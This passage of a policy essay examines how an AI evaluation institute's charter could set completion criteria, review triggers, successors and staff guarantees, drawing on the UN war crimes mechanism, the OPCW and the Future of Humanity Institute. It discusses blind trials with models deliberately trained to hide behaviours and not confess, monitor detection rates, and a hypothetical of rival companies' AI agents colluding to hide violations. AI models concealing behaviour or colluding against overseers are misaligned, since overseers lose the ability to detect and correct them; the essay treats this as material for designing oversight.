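In June, Council members broadly agreed that the Mechanism should close in an orderly way (UN News, *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears*, 2026), but they disagreed on how to do it. Russia wanted a fixed deadline for transferring every function, and considered the Mechanism's existence "absurd" now that it had no trials left. Most other members opposed a deadline. Latif's article in a Bosnian newspaper, *Kraj Haga, sloboda za Mladića?* (2026), reports that they feared for the enforcement of sentences and the protection of witnesses.

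The prosecutor's term ran out on 30 June with no resolution. Three days later Russia's foreign ministry announced that the Mechanism had ceased to exist, and accused it of manipulating data and using bureaucratic means to prolong its mandate, according to *Русија* (Sputnik Србија, 2026), from the Serbian service of Russian state media. *Εννέα χώρες απορρίπτουν τον ρωσικό ισχυρισμό περί παύσης λειτουργίας του Μηχανισμού* (Γαραντζιώτη, 2026) reports that nine of the Council's fifteen members rejected the claim on 6 August, saying the Mechanism was still operating under its statute and the Council's resolutions.

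The nine have the better reading, because the Council made continuation the default in 2010. But the founding resolution has the Mechanism continue "following each such review", and the Council did not say then what would happen if it failed to finish one. The default also covered only the institution, not the terms of its president, prosecutor and registrar, which all expired on the same day. Only the Council can appoint the prosecutor, so Russia can veto the appointment even though it cannot close the Mechanism alone.

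People drafting an AI institute's charter could avoid both problems by including two sentences, one to specify what happens if a review is late and the other to keep senior officials in office until someone replaces them.

### The chemical weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) kept operating after it finished its largest duty, which was to verify the destruction of declared chemical weapons. It enforces the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. Eight countries declared stockpiles, and OPCW inspectors watched them destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The treaty's latest possible deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023.

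This was a good completion criterion, since each country had declared how much it held and inspectors could measure what was left. But it covered only declared weapons. Syria had joined the treaty in 2013, and inspectors had never been satisfied that its declaration was complete.

The OPCW could justify continuing more easily than the March of Dimes could after polio. Its treaty had always required it to inspect chemical plants as well, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may be able to make weapons. That duty lasts as long as the industry does. Attackers had also used chemical weapons in Syria, in a Malaysian airport and in the English city of Salisbury. In 2018 the member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, which it had not been allowed to do. Governments rather than staff added this duty, over strong objections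 from Russia.

The OPCW also planned early. In 2011, twelve years before the last stockpile was gone, an outside panel led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus advised it on moving from destroying old weapons to preventing new ones.

Its size is harder to judge. It still had around 500 staff in 2023, although inspectors had spent most of their time at destruction plants and it had shed some posts as those plants closed during the 2010s. The yearly budget was about €75 million in 2010, fell below €70 million later that decade and had passed €80 million by 2024. Prices in the euro area rose by about a third between 2010 and 2024, so the later budget bought somewhat less. New investigations and a new laboratory explain part of the spending. Member states could have tested whether the rest was justified by asking what they would pay for an inspectorate if they were founding one in 2023 with no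 stockpiles to destroy.

### An institute that closed without a verdict

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University studied threats to human survival, including AI, from 2005 until April 2024. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it, and many people who now work on AI safety and governance spent time there.

By the Future of Humanity Institute's own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that the remaining staff's contracts would not be renewed. The institute blamed growing administrative friction with the faculty. Neither success nor failure was the reason it closed. The university praised the institute's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue such work, but did not name them.

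A success criterion might not have kept the institute open, because the dispute was about how a fast-moving research group fitted into a university department. The slow closure at least gave people time to move elsewhere. The institute's AI governance group survived because it had become an independent nonprofit in 2021.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher there for most of its existence, wrote a final report covering its history, its main ideas and publications, and his view of what went wrong, including that the institute had invested too little in its relations with the university. He also included advice for anyone who wants to start something similar. The report is valuable, and few closing organizations leave such a frank record, but it is one insider's account and contains only what Sandberg could publish. An institute that tests AI models would hold a lot of information that it could not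 publish.

### What an AI safety body would have to hand over

The table lists what an AI evaluator would probably hold on its last day.

| What it holds | Possible recipient | Risk if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous test material, such as questions about making pathogens, with correct answers | A government laboratory already cleared to hold it, or supervised destruction | Copies remain on old servers, where a thief would find the most useful facts already sorted |
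| Unpublished vulnerabilities | The national cyber agency for software flaws, and the developer for ways around a model's safeguards | Nobody fixes the flaw, and an attacker finds it independently |
| Evaluation software and past results | A regulator or another country's institute, with the harmless parts published | Nobody can rerun old tests, so later results have nothing to be compared with |
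| Access agreements with companies | A successor named in the agreement itself | Access ends on closing day and the successor has to negotiate from nothing |
| Staff with inside knowledge of unreleased models | The successor body or a regulator | The knowledge scatters, or goes to a rival developer |

People are often reluctant to destroy dangerous material in case it is needed later. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to two approved sites, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's members have put off destroying those last stocks since the 1990s because some scientists want them for research on vaccines and drugs. Before it closes, an AI institute should decide which test material a successor would need and destroy the rest. It will also need a list of every copy, which is much easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct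 at the end.

When an institute closes, it may still be keeping a vulnerability secret while a company repairs it. The company has less reason to hurry once the institute is gone, so each vulnerability needs a new owner and a date by which that owner will publish it or explain the delay.

Access agreements may be the hardest to transfer, because a company that trusts one group of evaluators with an unreleased model can refuse to trust another. If the original agreement names a successor, the company has to raise any objection publicly at signing instead of quietly letting access lapse later. Someone must also inherit the right to enforce confidentiality promises, since a body that no longer exists can't sue a former employee.

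The organization named as successor may be unable to do the institute's work. It could show that it can by rerunning ten old evaluations on the same models before the institute closes, while the staff who can explain any differences in scores still work there.

An institute should arrange for others to take over its duties before it closes, and start the transition while it still has enough staff to carry it out. For example, the UN mission in Somalia was due to close on 31 October 2026 after a two-year transition, supported by the Somali government, that handed its duties to Somali institutions and other UN staff. The UN force in Lebanon was due to close at the end of 2026, but Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says the Council was still considering what should follow it.

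### Making it safe for staff to finish

A job guarantee removes much of the staff's reason to prolong a mandate. If the institute's staff know they will move to a regulator on the same pay, they can report that a danger has passed without losing their salary.

British law has a model for transferring staff. When a business or service moves to a new employer, its staff usually move with it under regulations that preserve their existing terms. The regulations don't cover reorganizations within government, but official guidance tells departments to follow similar principles. Many staff at the Resolution Trust Corporation, which closed a year ahead of its original deadline, had a right to return to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

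The guarantee need not cost much. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, costs £60 million a year, and promises six months' pay, averaging £40,000, to anyone it can't place elsewhere. Paying everyone would cost £4 million, about as much as running the institute for 24 days. The promise would pay for itself if it brought a justified closure forward by a month.

The UN tribunals lost experienced lawyers as their target dates approached, which slowed the remaining trials. They asked for bonuses to keep staff until their posts ended, but the UN General Assembly never approved them. An institute could avoid such departures by making part of its payment to staff conditional on their staying until the handover is complete.

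The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years' service. Someone who must leave by 2030 has less to gain from the organization lasting until 2050. But the limit also forces out experienced people, which would hurt an AI institute that already struggles to recruit.

These arrangements don't remove every motive to resist closure. A director may lose status that no regulator can match, and staff who believe in the mission may oppose closing whatever they are paid. Guarantees could also make a wrongful closure easier, because comfortable staff have less reason to protest. Staff should therefore have a right to publish their objections before the institute closes, and the guarantee should not depend on their silence.

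Former employees also remain a cost long after they leave. The Mechanism's 2026 budget includes $5.1 million for the pensions of the two tribunals' former judges and the health insurance of their former staff, about a tenth of its spending after staff taxes. If an AI institute promises such benefits, its funder should set the money aside while the institute is open. Otherwise a successor will have to pay for them out of the budget for testing models.

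## A worked example: a charter for an AI evaluation institute

Suppose a government wants to open a national institute to test AI, with 150 staff and a six-year mandate. Its founders can settle the criteria, triggers, judges and closing arrangements before the institute tests its first model. The numbers in its charter and its three possible futures are illustrative.

### The draft charter

1. The institute exists to find dangerous faults in AI models before they cause serious harm. It has the five duties in the table and no others.
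2. A commission of seven outsiders decides whether the institute has met each criterion. Parliament appoints them for fixed terms, and the national auditor checks that they saw the full record.
3. The commission reviews the institute after two years and again in year 5. Parliament then votes on whether each standing duty should continue after year 6.
4. If parliament has not voted by the end of year 6, each standing duty continues for one year on the same budget and then ends.
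5. The minister may end a standing duty early only after the commission certifies that a successor is ready. Parliament may end any duty by law.
6. A change to a criterion applies only to assessments that start after its publication.
7. Before a duty ends, the institute hands its records, access agreements and open cases to the successor. Staff without a new post receive six months' pay.

| Duty | Type | Criterion | Evidence | Trigger | Judge | Successor |
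|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build open testing software | Finite | Two outside bodies have each maintained the tools for 12 months without help | Public record of repairs and releases | Criterion met; a review if this takes beyond year 4 | Commission | The two outside bodies |
| Test new models for dangerous capabilities | Standing | Each year, the institute tests every model it receives and lists those that developers withheld | Test records and developers' releases | Three licensed auditors each pass a blind trial | Commission, using the national measurement laboratory's results | The licensed auditors |
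| Establish whether a monitoring method works | Finite | The institute shows that the method catches at least 90% of planted violations, or that it does not | A blind trial, with one repeat allowed | An answer either way, or the end of year 3 | Commission | Developers, or a research funder if the question is still open |
| Investigate incidents | Standing | Each year, the institute publishes findings on 80% of serious incidents within 90 days | The national cyber agency's register | A regulator that can demand companies' logs completes five investigations alone | Commission | That regulator |
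| Advise government | Standing | Each year, earlier advice had warned of at least 80% of the new dangers that appeared | Dated advice, compared with events | The year 5 review | Commission, after the national auditor checks the dates | The government's chief scientific adviser |

The monitoring duty can end with a finding that the method doesn't work. Otherwise, the research team would continue indefinitely if the method failed.

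### How many faults to plant

The national measurement laboratory would run the blind trials, because it gains nothing from either result. It would train a dangerous ability or behaviour into some models, leave others clean, and ask the auditors to find the faults without telling them how many there are. An auditor would have to catch at least 90% of the faults to take over testing.

NASA sets the same standard for inspectors who look for cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft. They must show a 90% chance of detection with 95% confidence, and one approved method uses 29 flawed specimens (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021, *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*). An inspector who caught only 90% of flaws would have about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of finding all 29.

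But even a good auditor, one that catches 97% of faults, would fail a test requiring a perfect score on 29 faults more than half the time. Allowing a second attempt would help good auditors pass, but it would also raise the chance that a weak auditor passes from 4.7% to about 9%.

The charter therefore uses 70 faults, allows two misses, and gives each auditor two attempts with different faults. The chance that an auditor with a true rate of 90% misses at most two is

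0.9⁷⁰ + 70 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶⁹ + 2,415 × 0.1² × 0.9⁶⁸ ≈ 0.0006 + 0.0049 + 0.0187 ≈ 2.4%

where 2,415 is the number of ways to choose two faults from 70. The chance of passing at least one of two attempts is 1 − 0.9758², or about 4.8%, so a pass still supports the 90% rate at 95% confidence. The auditor that catches 97% would pass a single attempt about 65% of the time and at least one of two about 88% of the time.

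As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who called everything flawed would find every flaw. The trial therefore includes at least 70 clean models, and an auditor may wrongly flag no more than seven of the first 70. By the same arithmetic, meeting this limit supports a false-alarm rate below 20%. The limit is looser than the one for missed faults because a false alarm usually leads only to a second look.

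Planting 70 good faults would be hard. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country, and trained them not to confess. But the 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, so an auditor who recognized the behaviour in one model could more easily find it in three others. Training can also fail to produce the intended fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models in which only seven showed their intended behaviour often enough to pass. At that rate, the laboratory would have to build about 130 models to get 70 usable ones. Someone outside the laboratory should check each fault before the trial. Otherwise, an auditor could fail for not finding a fault that wasn't there.

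The trial's difficulty also depends on how the laboratory plants the faults. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, an AI investigator with the best set of tools identified the hidden behaviour in 58% of attempts overall. The rate was about 87% for one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the same tools helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. The charter should require a fixed mix of planting methods, because a laboratory could otherwise make its trial easier or harder without changing the pass mark.

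### Checking the draft against official guidance

British departments may create a public body only as a last resort. Under the Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm's-Length Bodies*, the body's work must pass at least one of three tests: it needs outside technical expertise, complete political impartiality, or someone independent of ministers to establish the facts. A minister confirmed in March 2026 that the process had not changed since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Arms Length Bodies* (2026). An institute that tests AI models would probably pass all three tests. Its founders would still have to explain why no existing body could do the work, which the draft does not do. The national measurement laboratory is an obvious candidate.

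A six-year body fits awkwardly into the British categories. The guidance describes executive agencies as permanent, while it describes temporary bodies as lasting less than three years. The closest match is a non-departmental public body, which lasts at least three years and has some independence from ministers.

Australia has firmer rules about endings. The Australian Department of Finance's *Reviewing an existing government body* requires every proposal for a new body to include a sunset or review date within ten years, or within five if the body addresses a short- or medium-term problem. If the task has a clear finishing point, the proposal must also describe how the body will end. The draft meets these rules if the commission completes its second review by the end of year 5.

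British guidance gives closure less attention. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body (ALB)* (2024) includes "review and/or closure arrangements" in a long list of things to settle at the start. HM Treasury's *Template Framework Document Executive Agencies* has a section on winding up. Departments must also name "critical success factors" in the business case, but they use these to compare ways of delivering a service, not to decide when the service is finished.

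The draft's two-year review matches British policy, which calls for a full review 18 to 24 months after a new body is fully running. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on the undertaking of Reviews of Public Bodies* tells reviewers to ask above all whether the body's function "remains useful and necessary", and they must also look for savings of more than 5%. Reviewers can measure the savings, but the guidance does not specify what would show that a function was no longer necessary, so the charter sets criteria for that.

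Departments often don't carry out the reviews they plan. They completed only 34% of those planned for 2016 to 2020. They completed 75 of 125 under the next programme, but it ended in March 2025 and the government has no plans for another, according to the Institute for Government's *The public bodies review programme*. The draft's review dates should therefore be in the statute, so that a minister can't quietly drop them.

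British ministers also appoint the lead reviewer, judge that person's independence and can reject the findings, although they must publish their reasons. The draft gives the appointments to parliament but omits the requirement to publish reasons. It should require the minister to respond publicly to the commission within 60 days.

### Three futures

| Year | Criteria met early | Auditors fail | Unclear evidence and a minister who wants closure |
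|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The institute releases its tools and starts testing | The institute starts testing, but no law yet licenses auditors | The institute finds two serious faults in 12 models |
| 2 | Two universities take over the tools; the monitoring method catches 69 of 70 violations | Parliament passes a licensing law | Nobody reports a serious incident |
| 3 | The universities complete their 12 months; three auditors pass | Five auditors find between 35 and 62 of 70 faults | The method catches 63 violations, then 64; two auditors pass and a third finds 66 faults |
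| 4 | The auditors take over testing | The best three find 63, 64 and 65 faults; the institute's own staff try the same trial and find 62 | The minister announces that the institute will close |
| 5 | A regulator takes over incidents | The commission reports that no successor is ready | The commission can't tell whether the institute prevented any harm |
| 6 | Advice passes to the chief scientific adviser and the institute closes | Parliament does not vote | Parliament has to choose |

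#### The criteria are met early

The charter works well at first. The monitoring duty ends in year 2 and the software duty in year 3, and nobody has to invent new work for those teams. Model testing passes to the auditors in year 4.

Treating the duties as separate leads to one bad result. After the testers leave, the charter keeps the advisers at the institute for two more years, even though they no longer work beside people who handle unreleased models. It would be better to let the commission move the advisers to the regulator in year 5, along with the incident investigators.

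A more serious problem is that nobody checks whether the auditors who passed in year 3 stay good. England made a similar handover with the auditing of local councils. Parliament abolished the Audit Commission in 2015, and from 2018–19 councils appointed private firms, according to the National Audit Office's *Progress update* (2023). The system failed gradually. Councils and similar bodies published 97% of audited accounts on time for 2015–16 but only 45% for 2019–20, according to Local Government Lawyer. *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*, from the local government ministry (MHCLG), puts the figure for 2022–23 at 1%.

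The pandemic explains part of the decline. But the Audit Reform Lab, which studied more than 300 councils, found that England did notably worse than Scotland and Wales, which also went through the pandemic but had different audit systems. A 2026 act created the Local Audit Office to appoint auditors and oversee their work, according to the UK government's *Local audit reform*. PSAA, the company that runs the national appointment scheme, expects its staff to move there by April 2027, about twelve years after the abolition, according to its *May 2026 update*.

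The charter can include two fixes from this history. Auditors should repeat the blind trial every year, with new faults. The institute, or the regulator once the institute has closed, should also keep ten testers for two years after the handover, with the legal power to take the work back.

#### The auditors fail their trials

This future is quite likely. In the American nuclear industry, experienced, already certified inspectors must find flaws in realistic test pieces. *Nondestructive Evaluation* (2008), from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, reports that the first-attempt pass rate is rarely above 50%. Certificates and licences are therefore weak evidence that an auditor can do the work.

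The charter rightly keeps the institute testing through year 6. Parliament then fails to vote, so testing continues for a year and stops at the end of year 7 with nobody ready to take over. The default clause has caused the gap that the blind trials were meant to prevent. To fix this, the charter should let model testing end by default only if the commission has certified a successor. Otherwise, testing should continue a year at a time, with a public hearing each year, until parliament votes to end it.

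That repair risks the opposite error, because the institute could now last as long as auditors kept failing. This could be unfair. In year 4, the institute's staff found 62 faults, fewer than the best three auditors did, so the charter was protecting the institute by holding auditors to a standard that its own staff couldn't meet.

The institute should therefore take every trial alongside the auditors. An auditor could qualify by finding 68 of the 70 faults, or by finding at least 63 and at least as many as the institute. Finding 63 supports a detection rate of 80% at 95% confidence, even with two attempts, so the public would still have some protection if the institute was weak. Under this rule, the best three auditors could take over in year 5. A one-fault lead over the institute may be luck, but if two groups are about equally good, there is little reason to favor the older one.

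#### The evidence is unclear and the minister wants closure

The monitoring method caught 63 and then 64 of 70 violations. Catching at least 68 would have shown that the method works, and catching 57 or fewer would have shown that it does not. The charter therefore ends the duty in year 3 and passes the open question to a research funder. This is reasonable because it prevents the institute from using an unanswered question to keep a team forever.

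Testing is more difficult. The charter requires three auditors to pass and only two have, so the minister can't close the function alone. British ministers have more freedom. In April 2025 one asked departments to justify every public body, with a view to closing or merging them, according to the Institute for Government.

But a minister who can't close the institute can still weaken it by halving its budget or leaving the director's post empty. The charter protects the institute's duties but not its budget. A revised charter would treat any budget cut of more than 20% in a year as a proposal to close the institute, so the commission would have to report on it first. It would also keep the director and the commission's members in office until someone replaced them.

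The draft also favours the institute whenever the evidence is unclear, because the minister has to show that a successor is ready while the institute never has to show that anyone still needs its work. In year 5 the institute should have to publish its break-even figure, the smallest fall in yearly risk that would justify its budget, and its evidence that it has achieved that reduction. Parliament may still decide wrongly, but members would know what their decision depended on.

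### Three attacks on the draft

A director could easily game the criterion for advice, because an institute that warned ministers about everything would have warned them about at least 80% of whatever happened. The charter can prevent this by requiring a probability for each warning and scoring it a year later by the square of the error. If a danger never appeared, the institute would receive a penalty of (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81 points, for having rated it 90% likely, but only 0.04 for having rated it 20% likely. The penalty for a danger that appeared without any warning would be a full point. The institute would then get its best expected score by stating the probabilities it believed.

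The incident criterion has a similar weakness, because investigators could meet it every year without ever finishing the hardest fifth of their cases. Also requiring them to finish every case within one year would fix that.

The successor for model testing may never exist. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the American laws on outside evaluators. California created an official designation for them in September 2026 but does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. The charter should therefore set a date, such as the end of year 2, by which a licensing law must be in force. If there is no such law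 by then, the regulator becomes the successor and starts hiring testers.

The blind trial measures only skill, and even a skilled auditor may hesitate to give a paying customer bad news. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could take risky securities to whichever agency would rate them highly. They propose that developers pay into a common fund whose administrator chooses the auditor. They also suggest hiding test cases in auditors' ordinary work, which would show whether they still report faults when they think the client is real.

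The draft also doesn't provide for dangers that nobody listed. Suppose that in year 4, agents from rival companies begin helping each other hide violations. The institute tests models one at a time, and its charter forbids adding a sixth duty. A repaired charter would let the commission open a temporary duty for 12 months with up to 15 staff, perhaps from the software team if its work is finished. The duty would lapse unless parliament adopted it with its own criterion and trigger. The institute could then respond to new dangers, but a director who claimed to have found one every year would have to persuade both the commission and parliament each time.

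However the charter is worded, the blind trial can't cover faults that nobody has imagined yet. The laboratory can add each unexpected fault to the next trial only after it has occurred.

### An evaluator that lives on grants

An independent evaluator with 35 staff could not carry out all five duties. It might keep model testing and the monitoring study, and publish its findings instead of advising ministers. It would have no legal right to access models or incident logs, so its criteria should cover only the work that companies allow, and it should publish a list of refusals.

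The main change is to what happens if nobody acts. A public institute can continue on its existing budget, but a charity closes when its grants run out, even if people badly need its work. Donors could reduce this risk by giving three-year grants, deciding on renewal a year before each grant ends, and paying for a reserve that covers six months of handover.

Donors should also not judge whether the work is finished. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. Its separate research and review committees both work independently of the sponsors. An AI evaluator could set up a review panel in the same way. If the evaluator wanted to become a licensed auditor, it would take the blind trial like any other candidate and have no part in planting the faults.

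### A safety team inside a company

A company will need its own testers for as long as it builds models, so outside auditors can't fully replace them. The testing duty would have a yearly target, such as finding 68 of 70 faults planted by an outside evaluator, but no completion criterion. The team would advise the company's board instead of ministers and have the right to publish its disagreement. Someone outside the company should lead any investigation into a serious incident, because the team may have approved the model involved.

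The charter could require executives who dissolve the team to publish, within 30 days, which criteria the team had not met and who is now responsible for each of its duties. It should also guarantee the team a fixed number of chip-hours a year rather than a percentage of computing power, which would be easier to dispute.

A trust could make these promises harder to break. Meta uses one to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta first put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' agreement. A similar trust could hold a safety team's budget and contracts, so that executives could not remove its staff for an unwelcome finding. But the Oversight Board still depends on Meta to top up the fund, and an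 AI company could end its safety team by letting the money run out.
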